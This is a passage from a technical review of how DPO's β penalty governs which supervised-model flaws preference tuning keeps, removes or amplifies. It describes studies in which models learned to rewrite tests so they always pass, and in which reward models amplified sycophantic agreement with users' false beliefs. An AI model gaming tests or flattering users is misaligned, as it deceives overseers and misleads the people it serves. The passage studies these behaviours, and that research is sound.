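|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 1.8 times |
| Supervised model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 1.9 times |
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 3.6 times |

The model trained without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but it scored lowest and wrote extremely long responses. The reference model was therefore useful, even though it ranked most pairs wrongly. It helped partly with stopping, since DPO taught a larger difference between the end-of-sequence probabilities of good and bad responses than the loss without a reference did.

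DPO at its best β also beat ORPO, which scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. Zephyr, trained using DPO with β at 0.1, scored 13.42. A method without a reference model can therefore appear to beat DPO if its developers compare it with DPO at a poorly chosen β.

The team then replaced the reference with stronger models. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.55 by itself, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.40. These are the best results across five values of β:

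| Model being tuned | Before DPO | Own supervised model as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it was related to the model being trained. Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, was worse after DPO with Mistral Instruct as its reference than before DPO. With a suitable reference, the best β rose to 1.0, compared with 0.01 for Mistral with its own supervised model as the reference.

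Much of the gain from a better reference is probably imitation of that model, which the tuned model never outscored, so the gain may not mean that a better reference raises the best score tuning can reach. When the reference differs from the starting model, the loss also pushes the tuned model's margins up to those of the reference, so the model can learn from the reference as well as from the labels. Even at β = 10, where the loss on a pair nearly vanishes once the tuned model's margin is half a nat above the reference's, Mistral scored 18.74.

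### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A group that included two of DPO's inventors ran a larger sweep in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses. Besides DPO, they tested IPO, which penalises the squared distance between a pair's margin and a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its margin passes a target. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 posts.

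With all three losses, the win rate rose as the models moved away from the supervised model and then fell as they moved further. Among the losses, IPO was the least prone to decline. Larger models were also less prone to it, while the 1B model started to decline almost at once. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends when applied to the newer Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

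The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a parabola in the divergence. But a parabola in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as divergence grows than that they follow Gao and colleagues' formula.

With a weak penalty, most models did best after training on about a quarter of the 92,000 pairs, then got worse as the divergence kept rising. Comparing the models only at the end of training would make the weak penalty seem responsible for a decline that stopping earlier could have avoided.

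Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because very different models can fit the preference pairs equally well. Suppose a reference model gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and the data contain one judgment preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, so a model that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and C 98%, even though nobody judged C.

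They also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences missing from the data, and the trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO runs were noisy, and one pair is far less data than any developer would use. Still, the result shows a gap in DPO's protection. A large β limits changes on the recorded pairs, including corrections, but it does not directly constrain responses that nobody compared.

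### A strong penalty can favour a simpler lesson

A model kept close to the reference may also learn something different from one allowed to move further away. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by sampling summaries from each tuned model and checking how well length predicted $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the change in a summary's log-probability. Length explained more of the change in smaller models, and at every model size it explained more when the penalty kept the model closer to the reference.

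They suggest that a model relies more on simple features of the preferred responses when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the supervised model. If raters tend to prefer answers that are both longer and more accurate, writing more may be the easier way to match their choices. The bluffing model from earlier could then learn to write longer bluffs instead of admitting ignorance more often.

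This can be true even though Liu and colleagues found that weaker penalties lead to longer answers. Suppose that under a strong penalty the changes in log-probability have a variance of 1, of which length accounts for 0.6. Under a weak penalty the variance is 100, of which length accounts for 20. Length's share of the variance falls from 60% to 20%, but its effect, measured in standard deviations, is almost six times as large.

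Adding an explicit length penalty to DPO didn't solve the problem either. It changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the models still got worse after moving too far from the supervised model, so they must have been exploiting something besides length.

### Sweeps on newer models

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found no downturn within the range of penalties they tested. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories using online DPO, in which the current model writes new pairs throughout training and another model judges them. A larger "gold" judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories. The peak rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest penalty they tried, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

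Such a weak penalty may have worked because the pairs were fresh, so the judge could evaluate whatever the model had started to write. But the training judge learned from the gold judge's labels, so both could miss the same flaws. In a related run at the default β of 0.02, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. A judge that is shown one story from the model at a time can't detect this repetition, which a reader would notice after two stories.

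The opposite pattern appears in *Learning from Saturated Data*, where Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on easy sums that it already solved every time and tested it on harder ones. Both solutions in each pair were correct, and the model itself chose the better one. Its choices agreed only weakly with those of a much larger judge.

| β | Accuracy on harder sums |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10.6% |
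| 0.1 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 13.6% |

A β of 0.1 halved the model's accuracy, and the model learned something useful only with a far stronger penalty. Training it to imitate correct solutions worked better still, reaching 14.6% accuracy. Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a strong penalty to noise in the model's judgements. The protective view predicts this need when the feedback contains little information.

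More informative feedback can reverse the effect. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compared ordinary DPO with a variant that also uses how strongly people prefer one response to another. At β = 0.25, the penalty was so strong that the extra information made no difference, and both versions gave the preferred response 34.0% of the time. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO gave the preferred response 50.0% of the time and the variant 65.0%.

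The choice of preference pairs sometimes matters more than β. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train a team of models, which then disagreed far too often. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut their disagreement from 93.9% to 72.5%, while adding preference pairs shared by the whole team cut it to 34.5%.

Across these sweeps, the best β ranges from 0.002 to 5. A β of 0.1 is often too strong when the feedback is informative, but not when the pairs are noisy. Some sweeps show no clear difference between settings. For example, *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) tuned a Mistral model on nursing notes, and the middle of three β values gave the best result by about 0.1 on a measure with a standard deviation near 3.

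### Other things that change with β

β also changes the size of DPO's updates. Let $\Delta$ be how far the tuned model's margin on a pair has moved from the reference margin. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start $\Delta$ is zero and the slope is $-\beta/2$. With plain gradient descent, a β ten times smaller therefore makes the first update ten times smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, supposes that learning effectively stops once the slope's size falls below some level τ. Solving for the margin at that point gives

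$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

if β is above 2τ, and no movement otherwise. With τ at 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the formula gives:

| β | Movement of the margin |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | none |
| 0.002 | 424 nats |
| 0.01 | 275 nats |
| 0.1 | 51 nats |

Experiments with Qwen3 4B followed this pattern. The divergence from the reference model was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but at 0.0005 the model hardly moved. The updates at that setting were too small, so the result doesn't show that the supervised model's behaviour is impossible to shift. Optimisers that rescale each update, such as AdamW, offset most of this effect, but Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW at very small β.

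The loss doesn't show the problem. Kruzhilov compared two runs, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their losses on held-out pairs were almost identical, but their divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 14 points.

Zhang and Ranganath showed that a lower loss can come with worse answers even when β is fixed. Liu and colleagues chose every checkpoint in their sweep by its loss, so some of the differences between their settings may come from when that rule stopped training.

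Training time can also differ between runs with different values of β. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) credits a stronger penalty with raising accuracy from 79.5% to 92.0% in a system that looks up insurance rules. But training lasted 500 epochs at β = 0.5 and 2,000 at β = 3, so the extra training could explain the whole gain.

A test in *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) has a similar problem. Mistral 7B did worse on logic questions after 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01 than after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. Pollanen concludes that training at the higher β did lasting damage, but the model that did worse had also trained for twice as long. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would have shown whether the extra training caused the drop.

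The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each β. The experiments in *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) suggest that a larger β makes training more stable and allows larger learning rates, but may lower the best accuracy a model can reach. A sweep with one learning rate will therefore favour whichever β suits that rate. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by trying at least six values of β with four learning rates each. They also plotted quality against divergence. After this tuning, the rival methods did no better than DPO.

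### What a win rate hides

Win rates alone can hide a flaw inherited from the supervised model, even in a well-controlled sweep. Suppose a weaker penalty makes a model's answers clearer on 90% of prompts but leaves it bluffing on the other 10%. The win rate would rise even though the model still bluffs. Judges' preference for long answers can also hide the bluffing, since a longer bluff may look more thorough. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, but the Reddit sweep used unadjusted win rates.

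Pollanen scored three 7-billion-parameter models on separate abilities at 13 values of β and found that the scores didn't rise and fall together. As β rose from 0.0005 to 0.1, Mistral's score on questions containing a negation fell by half, while its arithmetic score changed little. Mistral's logic score was positive only near β = 0.01, and even there the sign sometimes depended on the random seed. Each ability was tested with only two to four questions, so the results support measuring abilities separately but don't reliably show how β affects each one.

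Separating the prompts also has a theoretical basis. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, divide prompts into those where the reference model already matches an ideal policy and those where it is far from that ideal. They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO and many related losses can't improve the model on the second group without moving it away from the ideal on the first.

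Hu and colleagues' ideal model gives responses in proportion to human preferences, so moving away from it isn't always harmful in practice. If 70% of raters prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives it 70% of the time, DPO with β at 1 raises its share to 84%. Hu and colleagues count that as a loss, though most raters would probably welcome it. But we can't tell from an average over both groups whether gains on one came with losses on the other.

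### How a sweep could detect lock-in

To detect lock-in, researchers would need to pick specific flaws before tuning and measure how often the supervised model shows each one. They would also need to check that the labels favour the better behaviour, since no value of β can fix a flaw that the labels favour. After tuning at each β, they would measure how often each flaw appears in new responses, and separately check whether the tuned model still does well on prompts that the supervised model had answered well.

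The range of β matters as well. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an admission of ignorance to a bluff, and the supervised model admits ignorance 10% of the time. If all admissions earn the same reward, and all bluffs do too, the KL formula gives:

| β | Admissions of ignorance at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

The main sweep by Liu and colleagues and the story-writing sweep tested β only up to 0.1, where the penalty should be too weak to preserve a flaw like this one. If bluffing were still common at β = 0.01, unfinished training would be a likelier cause than the penalty. To show the penalty preserving the flaw, a sweep would need larger values of β or a supervised model that admits ignorance less often. If the supervised model did so only once in a million responses, β would have to be below about 0.06 before admissions outnumbered bluffs.

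The formula also predicts that the log-odds of the better behaviour, plotted against 1/β, will form a straight line, with a slope of 0.85 when 70% of raters prefer that behaviour. If the line flattens as β falls, something other than the penalty is preserving the flaw.

Training at each β would have to continue until the flaw's rate stopped changing. If the rate levels off near the value the formula predicts, the penalty is probably preserving the flaw. If it is still falling when training ends, the run was too short to tell.

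## Which supervised flaws preference feedback can remove

Weakening the penalty can't remove a flaw that judges score as highly as a sound alternative. The proof takes two lines.

Suppose a flawed response $y_f$ and a sound response $y_s$ earn the same reward $r$. By the formula for the optimum,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_f \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta} / Z(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta} / Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}$$

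β has dropped out, so the ideal tuned model keeps the reference model's odds at every β above zero. The reversal threshold agrees: when raters split evenly, logit(a) is zero, and no positive β is below it.

Preference tuning can even make a flaw more common. Suppose a supervised model bluffs 72% of the time, admits ignorance 8% of the time and writes gibberish the other 20%. If judges dislike only the gibberish, training with a weak penalty for departing from the supervised model removes it and leaves 90% bluffs and 10% admissions, the same 9-to-1 ratio as before.

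*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) notes that the odds between two responses with equal reward also stay the same under any training that multiplies each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. With such training, stopping early or resetting the reference model wouldn't change those odds either.

### When feedback penalises, ignores or rewards a flaw

The effect of a weaker penalty depends on which response the feedback favours. The bluffing model initially admits ignorance 10% of the time, and the table shows how often it does so at the optimum.

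| β | Admissions score 1 higher | Equal scores | Bluffs score 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 10% | 0.2% |

Lowering β corrects the flaw in the first column and has no effect on the one in the second. It worsens the flaw in the third column, where only a strong penalty preserves the few admissions the supervised model makes.

A flaw doesn't belong in the middle column just because responses with and without it score equally on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for responses that show it than for those that don't. This average gives extra weight to high scores. Suppose a judge always scores admissions 0 but is erratic about bluffs, giving half of them 1 and the other half −1. Training favours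 the bluffs that scored well, so the judge ends up encouraging bluffing, and admissions fall to 6.7% at β = 1 and 0.4% at β = 0.25.

Raters can also reward a flaw they never noticed. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this happens when the model being tuned writes the responses that raters compare. If the model's better answers also promote a brand more often, raters will tend to choose answers that promote the brand. The labels don't record why an answer won, so the reward model may learn to favour the brand as well as quality.

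### A multiplication task with a faulty checker

Li and colleagues tested the equal-score rule on a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answer with one of the 100 two-digit strings. A faulty checker accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string on each prompt. The team varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. The checker's error rate stayed the same throughout, at one accepted string out of the 99 wrong ones per prompt.

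The supervised model had two layers and 101,706 parameters. Its training targets included the designated wrong strings 3% of the time. It gave the correct answer with an average probability of 0.441. On average across prompts, 12.8% of the answers the checker would accept were wrong. Since correct and wrongly accepted answers both earn a reward of 1, the ideal tuned model would keep this share at 12.8% for every positive β.

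Li and colleagues calculated the share of passing answers that were wrong on each prompt before averaging across prompts. Pooling all the passes instead could make it look as if a model had learned to cheat when only its pass rates had changed. Suppose a model passes the checker 90% of the time on one prompt, always correctly, and 10% of the time on another, where half the passes are wrong. Wrong answers make up 5% of all passes. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100% without changing the share of wrong passes on either prompt, the pooled figure rises to about 25%.

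They then trained the model without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds and several training methods. The table shows how much the wrong share changed from its starting value of about 0.128.

| Training method | Wrong string accepted on one prompt | Same wrong string accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate chosen by checker reward | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, three times that learning rate | −0.098 | +0.600 |
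| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The model mostly unlearned errors that the checker accepted on only one prompt, even though the checker never penalised them on that prompt. In the first row, true accuracy reached 0.974 with these errors, compared with 0.840 when the checker accepted the error everywhere.

The increase of 0.028 is weak evidence of amplification because one of the ten runs collapsed to a wrong share of 0.56, while the median run ended at 0.11, slightly below the starting point. The other rows show a clear increase. At ten times the first row's learning rate, training amplified even the errors accepted on one prompt, and accuracy in that condition fell to 0.275.

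### Why shared parameters break the rule

The equal-score rule breaks down because prompts share the network's parameters, so an update on one prompt affects the others.

Suppose the checker accepts "37" for 3 × 4 and rejects it on the other 63 prompts. When the model writes "37" on one of those 63, training makes that answer less likely on that prompt and, to a lesser extent, on 3 × 4. If the checker accepts "37" on every prompt, training on any of them makes it more likely.

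A simplified calculation shows when each effect wins. This kind of training changes a response in proportion to its reward minus the model's average reward on that prompt, which here equals the pass rate $V$. An accepted string therefore gets a push of $1 - V$ and a rejected one a push of $-V$. If a share $u$ of the model's uses of the string falls on prompts that accept it, the combined push is proportional to

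$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

The pass rate started at about 0.475. A string that the model writes equally often on all prompts, and that passes on half of them, would get an upward push of 0.025. Once the pass rate reached 0.9, the same string would get a downward push of 0.4. Training can therefore amplify an error early and suppress it later.

The fuller version of this calculation, which weights each prompt by how strongly its updates affect the others, is still only a rough guide. It correctly predicted the direction of the other prompts' exact effect in 93% of the averaged conditions but only 70% of individual cases.

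A direct test supports the sharing of one network across prompts as the cause. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, so that no update could carry over to other prompts. The number of prompts on which the error was accepted then made almost no difference. Even when it was accepted on every prompt, the wrong share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959.

### What the penalty did to the useful suppression

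The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the ideal solution, including its wrong share of 0.128. When each error was accepted on only one prompt, accuracy fell from 0.978 without a penalty to 0.821 with β at 0.3, and the wrong share returned to its starting value.

About two-thirds of that loss probably came from restoring the errors. If 0.128 of accepted answers are wrong on average, accuracy can't exceed about 0.872 even if the checker accepts everything the model writes. The rest of the loss would come from rejected answers that the penalty keeps in use. Where training amplifies an error, the same pull towards 0.128 should help, so the penalty is useful when the supervised model's mix of answers is better than the one unpenalised training would reach.

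Repairing the checker can matter more than adjusting β. In another experiment, the supervised model had learned two wrong strings for each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one unique to that prompt, and the checker accepted both. One repair made the checker reject the shared string, and the other made it reject all the unique ones. Each repair eliminated 64 checker errors, so an error count alone would not distinguish them. However, accuracy reached 0.987 after the first repair and 0.909 after the second. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

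These results come from a tiny model with two-digit answers, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. A shared error in this task is an identical string, whereas a language model can make the same mistake in many different words. Li and colleagues did not test whether their account holds for language models, but studies of larger models show that flaws can persist or be amplified.

### Cheating learned from a few demonstrations

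*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a flaw that supervised training introduced by accident. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit two files, one with the solution and one with the test that checked it. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

The researchers collected demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every demonstration that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% (fewer than 200) of the resulting 15,599 examples involved cheating.

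Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this supervised training, and several others did after it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but cheated in 96.3% of its responses by the end, always by tampering with the test. One of the models that had discovered cheating without demonstrations changed the target number instead. The supervised data apparently taught a particular way of cheating. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same demonstrations but hardly ever cheated.

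Cheating and solving the puzzle earned the same reward, so the equal-score rule applies. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 40% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails. With a weak penalty, cheating should rise to only about 2.4% at the optimum. On a puzzle the model never solves, cheating should take over almost completely. The rule can explain cheating on puzzles too hard for the model, but not the fall in correct solutions that Khalifa and colleagues saw in two of the models. Shared parameters could explain that fall, since rewriting the test works on every puzzle.

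Two remedies worked well. Removing the cheating demonstrations before supervised training kept cheating near zero and gave the highest true success rate, about 78%. Deducting between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward when the model cheated brought cheating below 20% while true performance kept improving. With this deduction, the feedback penalised a flaw it had previously ignored. The study shows that a supervised flaw can grow during later training, but Khalifa and colleagues did not report or vary a KL penalty, so it does not show how much one would have restrained that growth.

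*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning quickly exploited the test. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept cheating to a minimum and brought accuracy close to that of training on the true reward. This reward anchored the model to the demonstrations in a different way, and it helped even though some of them contained cheating. One likely reason is that frequent cheating makes the model's output differ from the demonstrations, 90% of which were honest.

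### Wrong programs that persist without a penalty

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, wrongly accepted programs persisted but did not become more common. The KL penalty can't be the reason, because the runs set its weight, β, to 0 and used no reference model.

The models already made the same errors before this training. The study sampled from the three original models on 11 sources of error that recurred during training. For 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the original models' wrong programs that passed the weak tests as among the trained models'. In new runs of two of the models, doubling the training to 800 steps produced no detectable increase in these errors, although one of the two comparisons could have missed a modest rise.

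The feedback could do little to remove these programs, because a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. In about 12% to 14% of the GRPO response groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so GRPO positively reinforced only wrong programs.

Li and colleagues suggest that their theory could explain why flaws persisted in this study but were amplified in the study by Khalifa and colleagues. Each weak set of tests accepts different wrong programs, while rewriting the test file works on every problem. The theory doesn't fit exactly, because it predicts that errors accepted on few prompts will become rarer, and these did not.

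### Social bias that grows after DPO

Some flaws barely appear in the feedback. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) studied how models write about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They gave 16 models the start of a sentence in which someone discloses a gender identity, then used a classifier to detect continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for gender-diverse people than for men and women described in binary terms.

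| Model | Pretrained | Supervised | DPO from pretrained model | DPO from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO from the supervised model did not reduce the gap in any of the four cases and clearly widened it in two. DPO from the pretrained model substantially reduced the gap in both Pythia models, made little difference in Llama 7B and more than doubled the gap in Llama 13B.

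All the DPO runs used β = 0.1. Ovalle and colleagues varied the reference model, but the starting model changed with it, so the results can't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the starting point. The penalty also can't explain an increase above the reference model's level, because it pulls the model back towards that level.

The preference data are a more likely source of the increase. A search for related terms found about 1,300 examples across the three datasets, and some included stigmatising content. Supervised training on the preferred responses, which leaves out the rejected ones, may also have taught models to reproduce such content. Ovalle and colleagues did not test either explanation by changing the data.

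### Toxicity when the feedback targets it

Feedback aimed at a flaw can do much better. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. The preferred text in each pair was GPT-2's most likely continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was what GPT-2 produced when a classifier steered it towards toxicity.

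On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the loss on held-out data no longer improved.

Lee and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the model. DPO barely altered the parameters they had identified as promoting toxic words when active. Instead, it made small changes across the network that left those parameters less active, and the researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating them. Making a flaw less frequent therefore doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to show it.

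The experiment compared the original model with one DPO model and did not vary β. The reference was a pretrained model rather than a supervised one. The experiment shows that DPO can reduce an inherited flaw while anchored to the model that has it, but not whether the penalty caused the remaining toxicity.

### Sycophancy differs from prompt to prompt

Preference feedback can reward a flaw on some prompts and penalise it on others. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their prompts were factual questions with either a wrong suggestion from the user or an unjustified challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

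Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On the others, correction did.

They next sampled several answers to each prompt from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers selects more strongly for reward, much as lowering β does in training. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction and fell where it scored correction higher. A version of the model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model, but they tested only one such version and did not vary the KL penalty in training.

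Raters may cause the problem by choosing supportive answers or by sharing the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest it will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, though they haven't tested this.

One proposal is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward for agreeing with a false belief. If every agreeing response scores 1 higher than every correction, a deduction of 1 makes the scores equal, and the tuned model keeps the supervised model's rate of sycophancy. Reducing that rate would require a larger deduction. Either deduction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

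### Memorised code at three penalty strengths

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) tested how the strength of the penalty affects one inherited behaviour, memorisation. After fine-tuning, a model had memorised 319 of 3,526 code examples in one dataset, completing them almost exactly as written. The study then applied reinforcement learning with three penalty strengths and checked which of the 319 the model still reproduced.

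At each of the three penalty strengths, between 43% and 47% of the memorised completions remained. The study reports a clear correlation between a stronger penalty and more persistent memorisation, so the penalty probably had some effect. But on these examples the difference was at most 4 percentage points, and more than half of the memorised completions disappeared even under the strongest penalty tested.

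There is no obvious reason why a reward for useful code would be higher or lower for a memorised completion than for an equally useful new one. If the rewards were equal, the ideal solution would preserve the two completions' relative odds at every value of β, which could explain why β mattered so little. Equal rewards wouldn't explain the large overall loss of memorisation. Updates from training on other prompts could have caused that loss, or the reward may have been higher for different completions after all. To find out which, the researchers would need to compare the rewards for each memorised completion and its replacement.
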